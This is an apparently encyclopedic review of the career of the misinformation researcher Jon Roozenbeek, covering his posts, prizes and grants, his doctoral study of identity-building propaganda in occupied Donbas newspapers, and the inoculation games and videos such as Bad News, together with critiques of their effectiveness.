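# Jon Roozenbeek: his career and his research on propaganda and misinformation

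## Posts, honours and present role

Jon Roozenbeek is a Dutch researcher who studies propaganda, misinformation and conflict between groups. He directs the Influence and Technology Lab (ITLab), a research group that spans the University of Cambridge's psychology department and communication science at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, where he is Associate Professor. His doctorate, in Slavonic studies, was on the media of Russian-backed eastern Ukraine, and he still writes about the war there. He is best known for *Bad News*, a browser game that puts players in the role of a fake news producer, in the hope that they will later recognise the tricks they have used.

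Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Prebunking is any measure to protect people before they encounter a falsehood, while debunking comes afterwards. Roozenbeek works on a kind of prebunking called inoculation, in which he warns people about a manipulation and shows them a weakened example so that they resist the real thing later.

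### From Slavonic studies to psychology

Roozenbeek began as an area specialist. In 2016 he won a doctoral studentship from Cambridge and CEELBAS, a British training centre for research on eastern Europe, and he did his doctorate at Darwin College. He studied the identity that print and online media in the Donetsk and Luhansk "People's Republics" (the DNR and LNR) presented to residents and to the outside world. Separatists had declared the two republics in eastern Ukraine in 2014 with Russian backing. On his Cambridge student page, he listed native Dutch, fluent German, Swedish and Russian, and proficient Portuguese and Spanish, and said he was still learning Ukrainian.

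Roozenbeek soon branched out from his thesis. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on Reddit and the news cycle of the 2016 US election, and another on Wikipedia during the Ukrainian crisis. He also started working with Cambridge's psychologists on *Bad News* that year, according to King's College London's *War Studies lecturer receives prestigious international research award* (2025). His main partner was Sander van der Linden, who directs the Social Decision-Making Lab in the psychology department. The two published their first papers on fake news games in 2018 and 2019, while Roozenbeek was still a doctoral student. In 2018 he also won a WhatsApp award for social science on misinformation, and funding from the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, for putting research to practical use. By the time he received his PhD from Cambridge in 2020, he had a second line of research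 outside his thesis.

He stayed in van der Linden's lab on a postdoctoral fellowship from the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. *Jon Roozenbeek*, a profile from that period by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), already emphasises interventions for very large numbers of people, with Ukraine and Russia second, and lists *Harmony Square* and *Go Viral!* alongside *Bad News* among his games. He was still a postdoctoral fellow at Cambridge in September 2022, when he, van der Linden and the Bristol psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky published *'Prebunking' on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation*.

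### The King's years

He next became Lecturer in Psychology and Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. (A British lecturer is roughly an assistant professor, and some biographies use that title instead.) He started some time between September 2022 and May 2024, by which time the journalism conference Newsrewired listed him on its website as a King's lecturer. A start late in that period seems more likely, because the Social Decision-Making Lab still called him "our lab member" in February 2024, in *Congratulations to Jon Roozenbeek and Steve Rathje for becoming APS Rising Stars* (2024). This is weak evidence, since he kept a Cambridge affiliation while at King's and the lab might have called him a member anyway.

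The title of his post at King's College London covered both of his interests. *Dr Jon Roozenbeek*, his staff profile there, divides his research into modern propaganda and intergroup conflict, with the Russian-Ukrainian war as his speciality, and the understanding and countering of misinformation, disinformation and extremism. He also belonged to the Health Protection Research Unit in Emergency Preparedness and Response, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of health research in England. The unit connects to his earlier work, as he had already been studying vaccine misinformation for years.

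At King's, Roozenbeek taught two master's modules on emergencies, Disasters and Extreme Events and Responding to Terrorism. He kept his ties to Cambridge after changing employer. The one doctoral student listed on his King's profile, Yara Kyrychenko, was at Cambridge, where he and van der Linden supervised her jointly. He was also an Affiliated Lecturer in Cambridge's psychology department while at King's, according to an older profile by the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab.

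Cambridge University Press published both of his books in 2024. *Propaganda and Ideology in the Russian-Ukrainian War* grew out of his thesis. *The Psychology of Misinformation*, written with van der Linden, brings together the psychological work. By July 2025 King's also listed newer interests: the ethics of artificial intelligence, the reasons people support authoritarian leaders, and the market in fake likes, bot comments and political influence operations. Most of his present funding is for research on that market.

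He left King's between July 2025 and March 2026. On 8 July 2025 King's still described him as its lecturer. VU Amsterdam's *Banning 'Bad Bots'* (2025) announced on 23 October that he would "shortly" begin work in the university's Faculty of Social Sciences and Humanities, and by March 2026 Cambridge listed him as director of the ITLab. He therefore probably moved in the last months of 2025 or just after. Several websites are out of date. King's kept his staff profile online, and *Dr Jon Roozenbeek*, a page of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), still lists his King's job alongside his Cambridge affiliation. Anyone who places him at King's today is probably relying on one of these pages.

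### What he does now

The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Dr Jon Roozenbeek* gives the fullest list of his current titles: director of the ITLab, Associate Professor in Amsterdam, and Affiliated Lecturer in Psychology at Cambridge. He may also hold a Bye-Fellowship, an associate form of college fellowship, at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, which called him an "incoming Bye-Fellow" on 3 September 2026. His University of Cambridge departmental profile, *Dr Jon Roozenbeek*, did not mention the fellowship at the start of December, so it is unclear whether he has taken it up.

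Although his professorship is in another country, he does a fair amount of teaching at Cambridge. He coordinates the MPhil in Psychology, a master's degree, and lectures and supervises for undergraduate courses, including one on data science and one on influence and persuasion in the digital age. The Social Decision-Making Lab also lists him as a supervisor for a course on socialist Russia from 1917 to 1991.

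The ITLab is small. According to the Influence and Technology Lab's *People* page, its core in 2026 consisted of Roozenbeek, Kyrychenko (by then a postdoctoral fellow), the doctoral student Malia Marks, who studies the psychology of support for authoritarian government, and a few affiliates and visiting students. One affiliate, Anton Dek, is a data scientist at Cambridge's business school who knows the illicit and "grey" markets of the post-Soviet world. Kyrychenko and Dek are both from Ukraine. The University of Cambridge lists the group's current projects, which cover the trade in fake accounts, wartime propaganda, generative AI, behaviour on social media, the measurement of psychological traits, and the gap between how well interventions work in trials and outside them. This is a wide range for so few people, and the lab relies on partners elsewhere, including the Kyiv School of Economics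 and several Italian universities.

Cambridge credits him with more than 70 peer-reviewed publications and places him among the top 1% of the world's most-cited scientists. He did much of the work behind these figures and his prizes with collaborators.

### Prizes

Roozenbeek's first large award was the Brouwer Trust Prize of €100,000, which the Royal Holland Society of Sciences, a Dutch learned society, gave to the game *Bad News* in January 2020. The University of Cambridge (2020) described it as a prize for initiatives that strengthen trust in society. Roozenbeek shared it with van der Linden and with DROG, the group of academics, journalists and media experts with whom he had developed the game. Churchill College, where he was then a By-Fellow, reported in *Bad News game wins Brouwer Prize* that more than a million people had played it by then. The jury praised the project's scientific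 basis and hoped the money would help spread the idea of "psychological vaccination". The evidence was still new, resting largely on papers from 2018 and 2019, so the jury was partly counting on future research. Some biographies call the prize the Brouwer Trust in Science Award.

Also in 2020, he won the frank Prize in Public Interest Communications, which the University of Florida gives for research in that field. Van der Linden has won it too, according to the Royal Television Society's *Sander van der Linden*.

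Four years later, in 2024, Roozenbeek received two honours. In February, the Association for Psychological Science, an international society based in the United States, named him a Rising Star. The University of Cambridge (2024) explained that this title goes to outstanding members in the first stage of their careers after the doctorate, so it recognises a person's early record rather than any one finding. Roozenbeek received it individually, in the same round as Steve Rathje, a former doctoral student in the Cambridge department who had also worked with him. Falling Walls, a Berlin foundation that holds a yearly science summit, then made him a winner in its social sciences and humanities category. He shares that award with the members of the Social Decision-Making Lab, according to Falling Walls' *Jon Roozenbeek*.

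In July 2025 Roozenbeek won the Jim Sidanius Early Career Award from the International Society of Political Psychology, announced at the society's conference in Prague. The society has given an early career award every year since 1982, for exceptional achievement within ten years of the PhD. The other winner that year was Emily Kubin, then a visiting researcher at Oxford. The society recognised Roozenbeek for his work on misinformation, war and media effects, and this is the only prize on the list that plainly covers both halves of his career. He called it "an individual recognition for a group effort". He also used the occasion to argue for publishing null results, meaning studies that fail to confirm their hypotheses, and told King's College London that he thought his best work was the work that had challenged his own earlier findings.

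### Grants

Two large grants on closely related subjects fund his current work. In October 2025, the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) awarded him a Vidi grant for a project on the economy of digital influence operations. Vidi grants go to researchers some years past the doctorate who want to build their own group. The NWO funded 149 of 778 proposals (19%) in that round, with up to €850,000 each over five years, according to Radboud University's *NWO Vidi grants for research into inequality, ammoniac and the reading life*. The Influence and Technology Lab (ITLab) acknowledges on its website that the grant funds it. When VU Amsterdam asked how winning felt, Roozenbeek replied "could have done worse!", an understatement from Drenthe, a province in the north-east of the Netherlands.

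VU Amsterdam's *Vidi awards for experienced VU researchers* (2025) summarises the case for the project. According to the summary, measures aimed at individuals, such as media literacy games, have shown some promise but have had limited effect in the real world, and changing social media algorithms is hard because it needs the companies' cooperation. Roozenbeek therefore proposes to target the people who sell bot networks and fake engagement. Grant applicants tend to be hard on earlier approaches to make room for a new idea, but this criticism also applies to his own work, since *Bad News* is a media literacy game.

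In September 2026 the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded him a Starting Grant for "The Digital Manipulation Economy", or DiME. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) names the University of Cambridge as host, meaning the institution at the time of application. He was one of three Cambridge winners that year and the only one in the social sciences and humanities. The list doesn't include sums for individual projects. The University of Oxford's *Exceptional early-career researchers awarded 2026 European Research Council Starting Grants* (2026) puts Oxford's four grants at €1.5 million each over up to five years. Across Europe 421 researchers shared €705 million, an average of about €1.67 million each, so Roozenbeek's grant is probably close to those figures and much larger than the Vidi.

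## The doctorate: why Russian propaganda in Donbas failed to build an identity

Roozenbeek has traced his doctorate to the people he met on the Maidan, Kyiv's Independence Square. Months of pro-European demonstrations there ended in February 2014, when President Viktor Yanukovych fled. Armed men in unmarked uniforms then took over Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. Protests against the new government spread through Donbas, the industrial region of eastern Ukraine made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts (provinces). On 6 April protesters occupied the regional administration building in Donetsk and declared the DNR. The LNR followed three weeks later. Russia sent troops and equipment, and after heavy fighting in 2014 and early 2015 the front line hardly moved until the full-scale invasion of 2022.

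Many scholars had studied how Russian, Ukrainian and western media covered this war, but few had looked at what the two republics published for their own residents. Roozenbeek (2019) examined this material in his doctoral thesis, *Media and Identity in Wartime Donbas, 2014-2017*, supervised by Rory Finnin, a Cambridge scholar of Ukraine. He used two terms from social psychology, the ingroup (the group a person identifies with) and the outgroup (a group that person sees as "them"). He argues that the authorities described the outgroup in great detail but said almost nothing about the ingroup.

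### How he read almost 100,000 articles

For the first two chapters, Roozenbeek read laws, decrees, speeches, press conferences and internal correspondence to find out how the authorities took control of the press and what they wanted from it. The data supplement to *Media and Identity in Wartime Donbas, 2014-2017* includes translations of emails and media strategy documents.

For the other three chapters, he collected almost 100,000 articles from newspapers and news sites. The largest part he describes in detail is 42,423 articles, about 7.7 million words, from 26 local newspapers in the DNR and LNR. He could only use papers that put their archives online and allowed automated copying, so the sample is uneven, with one commercial paper from Luhansk, *XpressKlub*, supplying 46% of the newspaper articles.

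Nobody can read that much closely, so he began with topic modelling, in which a computer sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. The researcher doesn't tell it which subjects to look for, which makes it harder to pick only the quotations that suit an argument. Roozenbeek used a version called non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts from a large table, V, with a row for each of m articles and a column for each of n words. Each cell records how often the word occurs in the article. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

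V ≈ W × H

W has m rows and k columns, and shows how strongly each article is linked to each of k topics. H has k rows and n columns, and shows how strongly each word is linked to each topic. A topic is therefore a ranked list of words, such as "team", "competition" and "tournament", and a person has to decide that it is about sport. Roozenbeek chose k separately for each newspaper, using a score that measures how similar the contexts of a topic's top words are. He also tried two other methods on a Luhansk paper. One mixed house fires into a topic about schoolchildren, and the other mixed in coal mines.

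One small newspaper had too few articles for this to work, so he weighted individual words instead. The method, term frequency-inverse document frequency, gives a high score to a word that is common in one text and rare elsewhere. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a collection of 1,000 articles. In one article of 100 words, "city" occurs five times and "embroidery" twice. "City" appears in 800 of the 1,000 articles, and "embroidery" in only ten. Using base-10 logarithms:

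- city: 5/100 × log(1,000/800) = 0.05 × 0.097 ≈ 0.005
- embroidery: 2/100 × log(1,000/10) = 0.02 × 2 = 0.04

"Embroidery" scores about eight times higher, although it occurs less often, because it better distinguishes this article from others. Roozenbeek calculated such scores for successive periods to see which words gained or lost importance.

The computer's work ended there. He grouped topics into themes and themes into narratives by hand, and then read individual articles closely.

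### What the newspapers printed

Twenty of the 26 newspapers had enough text for a topic model, and together they produced 252 topics. Roozenbeek classed 127 of these, about half, as "business as usual": sport, culture, schools, home and garden, crime, local administration and the local economy. Papers in occupied Donetsk carried recipes, news of chess tournaments and warnings about ice fishing. Newspapers could even print some criticism of the authorities, such as residents' complaints that they couldn't afford meat or sugar on their pensions and salaries.

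A second narrative, "war and memory", presented the fighting as a repeat of the Second World War, with Ukraine in the place of Nazi Germany. In 2013, before the conflict, war coverage in *Makeevskii Rabochii*, a large paper, was partly about a local member of parliament who had organised a car rally to Berlin. After the fighting began, the topic model linked "war" in the paper's coverage with "holy", "memory" and "our". The papers celebrated the victory of 1945 as an achievement of Donbas. They hardly mentioned the Soviet Union, which surprised Roozenbeek because Soviet nostalgia is so common in Russian media.

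He considers the third narrative, "loss and guilt", the most important. In this narrative, Donbas had lived uneasily but peacefully with Ukraine until extremists captured the government in Kyiv, and Ukrainians were guilty of letting it happen. The hostility was therefore aimed mostly at the army and the government, less at Ukrainians in general, and both republics kept Ukrainian as a state language.

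The newspapers did much less to define an ingroup. "Novorossiya", or New Russia, is the tsarist name for lands north of the Black Sea, and Vladimir Putin had revived it to claim the region for Russia. Only one of the 26 newspapers, *Novorossiya*, regularly used the word for a shared identity. In the others it appeared mostly as a name, for example for a new grape variety. The newspapers made little more use of the "Russian World", the idea of a civilisation that extends beyond Russia's borders. In the LNR, it was the name of a school literacy programme.

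News sites addressed outsiders as well as residents. The authorities set up around forty of them between 2014 and 2018, according to Roozenbeek's *Identity and Ideology in Online Media* (2024). In his thesis, he found "business as usual" narratives online too, along with ones about the cost of the war and "shaming the enemy". Shaming an enemy assumes a relationship that one side has betrayed, which made sense to readers in Donbas. For foreigners, the sites left out the shared history and only tried to discredit Ukraine, sometimes in English.

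The University of Cambridge later summed up the print findings as half "business as usual" and some 36% "shaping of identity". These are percentages of topics, which vary widely in how much coverage they represent. *XpressKlub* has 18 topics for 19,543 articles, while a newspaper in the mining town of Torez has 14 for 190. Sorting the topics into categories also required judgement. A topic about utilities and street maintenance in *Donetsk Vechernii* appears in his tables under both local administration and group identity. The broad pattern is probably right, but the exact shares might not be.

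### Kramatorsk under occupation

Roozenbeek was able to make something close to a before-and-after comparison in Kramatorsk, a city in Donetsk oblast that DNR forces held from April 2014 until the Ukrainian army retook it in July. He collected about 22,000 articles from two local outlets, *Tekhnopolis* and *Novosti Kramatorska*, and sampled roughly equal numbers from five periods between 2013 and 2016.

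Before the war, both outlets wrote about local matters and rarely referred to Ukraine as a nation. During the Maidan protests, they published conflicting opinions. Under occupation, reports on festivals and art faded, and no DNR equivalent replaced them. The occupiers courted the public by cutting the bus fare from 3.5 to 3 hryvnias. Neither outlet used the word "Novorossiya" during the occupation, although DNR officials proclaimed a Novorossiya confederation in May.

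After the army returned, both outlets became openly patriotic. *Tekhnopolis* had ignored the Cossack holiday of 14 October in 2013, but a year later it reported on soldiers visiting a school for the occasion. *Novosti Kramatorska* backed a new opening lesson on love for Ukraine, and reported that activists planned to sit in on teachers who had sided with the occupiers. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker has argued that identities can crystallise suddenly in a crisis, and Roozenbeek thinks Ukrainian identity did so in Kramatorsk.

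He also infers that the DNR had no identity project to offer there, since it controlled what the papers printed. This inference is less secure. In mid-April *Novosti Kramatorska* could still describe the Ukrainian recapture of the local airfield as a "liberation", and DNR activists took over the paper only in late May. That left them only about six weeks, in a city under fire, to construct a national identity. Roozenbeek suggests that the DNR may have avoided the subject because nobody knew whether it would end up part of Ukraine, part of Russia or independent.

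### The case for failure

The argument is much stronger for the territories that the DNR and LNR kept, where the authorities had years to build an identity and controlled the press. In June 2014 DNR officials detained the editor of *Donetsk Vechernii* for several hours, and he had to retire. Separatists burned down the office of the Torez paper after its journalists refused to change their editorial line. By the time of the study, 21 of the 26 newspapers were official DNR outlets, and both republics had passed restrictive media laws.

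The authorities also had instructions. A strategy document leaked to German newspapers in 2016, which many attribute to the Kremlin official Vladislav Surkov, called for an ideology of "cultural sovereignty" in occupied Donbas and for a benevolent image of Russia based on the Russian World. The authorities had history to draw on as well, since part of Donbas had declared itself a Soviet republic in 1918. So they had the means, a plan and the material, but still produced very little. The leaked document is Roozenbeek's best evidence, because it makes it hard to argue that nobody in Moscow had thought of building an identity. He also cites a 2016 master's thesis by Kateryna Boyko, who found that even the weekly *Novorossiya* was unclear about whether its readers' future lay in Ukraine, Russia or independence.

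I would put more weight on "thin" than on "absent", though.

The newspapers referred constantly to "our republic", praised the miners who had forged the "Donbas character", and could draw on local heroes of 1945. Sports pages may also foster a shared identity, though less openly. Michael Billig, a social psychologist whom Roozenbeek cites, uses the term "banal nationalism" for the way readers learn which side is theirs from everyday items such as match reports. The DNR and LNR both fielded "national" football teams against Abkhazia, and one match report listed a battalion commander among the guests of honour. On this view, some of the "business as usual" coverage was a way to make the republics feel normal, and Roozenbeek grants that sport could help people accept the new order.

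After the 2022 invasion, he told the University of Cambridge that the identity-building propaganda he could find was "vague, poorly conceived, and quickly forgotten". He argued that the Kremlin had overestimated how much support for Russia its stories about Ukrainian fascists had created, and that this was a key reason the invasion went so badly. In his 2024 book, *Propaganda and Ideology in the Russian-Ukrainian War*, he extends the argument and concludes that Russia's campaign in Ukraine was amateurish.

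That judgement is based on the assumption that Moscow consistently tried to build an identity but did it badly. The leaked strategy supports this, but the diplomacy of the time is evidence against it. Under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which Russia signed, the two territories were to return to Ukraine with a special status. That plan would have been harder to carry out if people there had a firm sense of their own statehood or of belonging to Russia. The propaganda may therefore have been thin as much because Moscow was undecided as because it was incompetent.

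Roozenbeek thought even weak propaganda could do harm. He worried that Western politicians and pundits might use the Novorossiya story to press Ukraine to give up land, and he called for "pre-bunking" it worldwide.

### Did readers believe it?

Roozenbeek writes that his thesis does not examine the propaganda's effects on opinion, partly to limit its scope and partly because reliable polling in the DNR and LNR was so difficult. Yet the University of Cambridge reported his view that the identity-building efforts "likely had little effect" on Russian-speaking Ukrainians in Donbas. This may well be true, but counting what newspapers printed can't show how readers responded.

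There is good evidence that Russian media can move opinion in Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas used the fact that Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian communities near the border and not others, for reasons largely unrelated to politics. They estimated that reception substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the 2014 elections. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia. The broadcasts were less effective among firmly pro-western voters, and sometimes backfired with them.

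This doesn't refute Roozenbeek, since it concerns a different medium, voters outside the occupied territories, and party choice rather than identity. But it does expose the largest gap in his evidence, which is that he studied only text even though television was the most important news medium in eastern Ukraine. The authorities took Ukrainian channels off the air in Donetsk in August 2014, so a resident who found no "we" in the local paper could have found one on Russian television.

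In *Through the Dark Matter*, Babenko starts from nearly the opposite premise, that Russia did come to dominate discourse in Donbas and that a significant part of the population accepted its dominance. She explains this by the region's colonial past, drawing on historical analysis and her own reflections on the war. Like the thesis, her work does not measure media effects. But it suggests that local newspapers may have mattered less than older loyalties. If so, the newspapers' failure to create an identity would tell us little about how people felt.

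The most direct evidence comes from surveys by Gwendolyn Sasse and Alice Lackner, which Roozenbeek cites. They found that about 55% of people in the DNR and LNR wanted to remain part of Ukraine, and that only about 12% thought of themselves as "DNR/LNR residents". Both figures were stable between 2016 and 2019. The 12% figure fits his argument well, because few people had adopted the label after five years of hearing about "our republic". The 55% figure is weaker support, because up to 45% did not say they wanted to stay in Ukraine. The surveys also began two years into the conflict, so the stable figures could mean either that the propaganda had no effect or that it had already had its effect by 2016.

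Roozenbeek regards the propaganda's lack of a "we" as a basic flaw in any attempt to create lasting division. But Elise Giuliano, whom he cites, found that a sense of abandonment by Kyiv drove separatist feeling in Donbas more than identification with Russia did. If so, resentment of Kyiv might have been enough to keep people from resisting, even without a new identity.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to track the same people's views over time and know what they read and watched, or compare similar towns that received different media. Neither is really feasible under occupation. People who risk punishment for a wrong answer may hide their views, and there are no free elections to compare their answers with. Indirect survey questions, which hide each person's answer, would help a little. Interviews with people who have left are safer, but those who leave probably differ from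 those who stay. Perhaps the most promising option is to combine old maps of television reception with surveys in towns that Ukraine has retaken, although people there also have reasons to be careful about what they say.

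## The Cambridge laboratory: can people be inoculated against misinformation?

In January 2017, when Roozenbeek was early in his doctorate on the Donbas press, Sander van der Linden published a study of climate misinformation that received extensive press coverage. Both men were Dutch and interested in propaganda, and within the year they were running pilot studies of games about fake news. Roozenbeek recalled in Falling Walls' *Jon Roozenbeek's Innovative Battle Against Propaganda and Misinformation* (2024) that the spread of fake news on social media had looked to them like "a relatively straightforward problem" at the time.

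Van der Linden brought the theory, which came from the psychologist William McGuire. After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners chose to move to communist China, and many Americans blamed brainwashing. McGuire thought the men had been vulnerable because they had never heard their beliefs attacked, according to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024). In the 1960s he showed that students held on to a belief better if they had first read the arguments against it along with a rebuttal. One of the beliefs he tested was that they should brush their teeth after every meal.

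McGuire had worked with beliefs that nobody disputed, but van der Linden tried the method on climate change, with 2,167 American adults. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a misleading petition. A short warning beforehand preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal about two thirds, as van der Linden and Roozenbeek report in *Psychological Inoculation Against Fake News*.

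A rebuttal like that protects against one claim, and nobody can write one for every falsehood in advance. Roozenbeek and van der Linden therefore decided to teach people the techniques behind many falsehoods by having them use those techniques themselves. They first developed a card game with DROG, Ruurd Oosterwoud's Dutch group, and tested it with 95 pupils aged 16 to 18 at a Dutch school. Those who played it then rated a made-up article about refugees as less reliable than a control group did. The sample was too small to show much, but the result was enough for them to continue, and the online game *Bad News* was released in February 2018.

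### One badge, step by step

*Bad News* takes about 15 minutes. The player builds a fake news business on an imitation of Twitter, gaining followers without letting a credibility meter fall to zero. The player can earn six badges, for impersonation, emotional content, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

The impersonation badge comes first. The player tweets about something frustrating and gains a few followers, then poses as Donald Trump, NASA or the children's channel Nickelodeon and announces a war with North Korea, an approaching meteor or the end of *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Replies from users who fall for it appear on the screen. The player then sets up a news site by choosing a name and a slogan, and learns how easy it is to look professional.

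In McGuire's terms, seeing people taken in is the warning. The hoax is the weakened dose, since it is too silly to mislead the player. Knowing how the trick works is the rebuttal. To test whether this knowledge carries over to new cases, the researchers showed players a tweet that was not in the game. It came from a fake HBO account and was about a delay to *Game of Thrones*.

Two later games had government partners. The US Department of Homeland Security helped develop *Harmony Square* (2020), in which players turn the residents of a peaceful town against each other over a statue of a pineapple. The UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations supported *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation.

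### The first large test

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, included a voluntary survey in *Bad News* for the game's first three months. About 14,200 people rated the reliability of tweets from 1 to 7 both before and after playing.

The average rating of the fake HBO tweet fell from 3.00 to 2.30. Ratings of two other fake tweets, one promoting a conspiracy theory about Bitcoin and one attacking the mainstream media, fell by about half a point each. The effect sizes were between 0.30 and 0.36 on Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Ratings of two true tweets, about Trump's border wall and Brexit, hardly changed. People on the left and the right improved by similar amounts, and those who had been more credulous to begin with improved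 more.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Roozenbeek and van der Linden considered it unethical to turn half the visitors away from a free educational game. But they could have let everyone play and asked a random half the questions only before playing and the other half only after. The players had also chosen to take part, and three quarters of them were men.

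The next collaborators filled some of these gaps. Melisa Basol led a randomised trial in which 198 people played either *Bad News* or Tetris (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020, *Good News about Bad News*). The *Bad News* players became better at spotting manipulation in 18 invented tweets. Thomas Nygren, a Swedish education researcher, worked on tests in several countries and in Swedish classrooms. Rakoen Maertens followed players for weeks to see how long the effect lasted.

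### Ninety-second videos

Games only reach people who want to play them. "We feel we're all gamed out," van der Linden told the Pulitzer Center. In 2021 Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, approached him about making videos. He and Roozenbeek worked with Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky to make five cartoons, each about a minute and a half long, on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers about one of these techniques, explains it and illustrates it with a harmless example, such as a clip from *Family Guy*.

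In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested the cartoons in six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they examined the data. The control group watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then judged ten social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative or a neutral version. The researchers measured discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of the two kinds of post. This design was better than the 2019 one because merely becoming suspicious of everything would not improve a person's discernment.

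In the first five experiments, one for each video, the effects on discernment were:

| What participants judged | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Whether the post used the technique | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| Whether the post was trustworthy | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Whether they would share it | 0.10 to 0.22 |

The videos therefore taught recognition well but had less influence on trust and still less on sharing. The effect on sharing was not statistically significant for two of the five videos. The sixth experiment retested the emotional language video, and the effects were larger on all three measures.

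The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a single headline and picked the technique it used from four options. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. The researchers compared the viewers with similar users who had not seen a video, and collected 22,632 answers in all. Viewers were about 5% better at naming the technique. The effect size on Cohen's *h*, which measures differences between percentages, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. It was 0.13 for the false dichotomy video and 0.05 for the emotional language video.

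At about five cents a view, even a small effect could be worthwhile. But every headline in the YouTube test was manipulative, and one of the four answer options was "none of these", so viewers who had only become less willing to choose it would also have scored better. A yes-or-no question would have left more room for such blanket suspicion to raise scores.

### More discerning, or only more distrustful?

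Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, psychologists at the University of Southampton, raised a similar objection to the games. They used signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

Suppose a player sees 100 true and 100 false headlines before the game, and believes 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After the game the player believes only 20 of the false ones. On false headlines alone this looks like a success, but the result could have come about in two ways:

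| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After, if more discerning | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| After, if more distrustful | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |

The last column is a standard measure of discernment:

*d′* = *z*(share of true headlines believed) − *z*(share of false headlines believed)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. Before the game, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. After the game, the distrustful player's *d′* is also about 1.1 (0.25 + 0.84), so the player has become no better at telling the two kinds apart.

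The difference matters more in ordinary life, where most news is true. In a feed of 90 true and 10 false headlines, this player would have judged 78 correctly before the game. After it, the discerning version would get 80 right, and the distrustful version only 62.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). They measured discernment as the area under a curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the 2019 data, the score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91 (*d* = 0.17), while the shift towards answering "false" was more than twice as large (*d* = 0.40). In Basol's trial, discernment among *Bad News* players rose from 0.73 to 0.75,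 which could easily have been chance, and the shift towards "false" was again large. They concluded that the games mostly make people more distrustful and might do harm.

They also attributed the gain in 2019 to the choice of true tweets, which were about Brexit and Trump's wall. Many players already knew these to be real and rated the tweets close to the top of the scale before the game. Even a player who had become more suspicious of news in general had little reason to doubt them afterwards. This is a serious flaw in the original study, because the two tweets were its only check on whether the game had made players more distrustful in general.

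Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, followed up with a preregistered experiment on 150 Indian participants. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear gain in discernment (*d* = 0.45), but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half their participants and found no gain in discernment (0.73 before the game, 0.72 after). They had planned their sample to detect effects of about 0.30, so they can't rule out a smaller one.

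Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell University, objects to teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques at all, because reliable sources use them too. In the Pulitzer Center article, he gives the example of an emotional but true *New York Times* front page from May 2020, which listed the names of people who had died of COVID-19. Van der Linden replies that people judge more accurately once they know several signs of misinformation.

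Roozenbeek responded to criticism of the games by changing them. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors added exercises in which players judge examples and learn whether they were right. Across six experiments, the exercises improved discernment compared with the game alone, mainly because people got better at recognising real news. The improvement was modest, though. In the largest experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list from this paper, with 2,558 people, players who got feedback improved by only *d* = 0.06. Those who played without it did not improve, and their answers shifted more strongly towards "false". In a later experiment with 882 people, the improvement was larger (*d* = 0.19) and distrust did not rise.

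The broadest reply to the critics is Simchon, Zipori and colleagues' *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improve discernment without making people more distrustful. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment, but it uses the same kind of analysis the critics had asked for.

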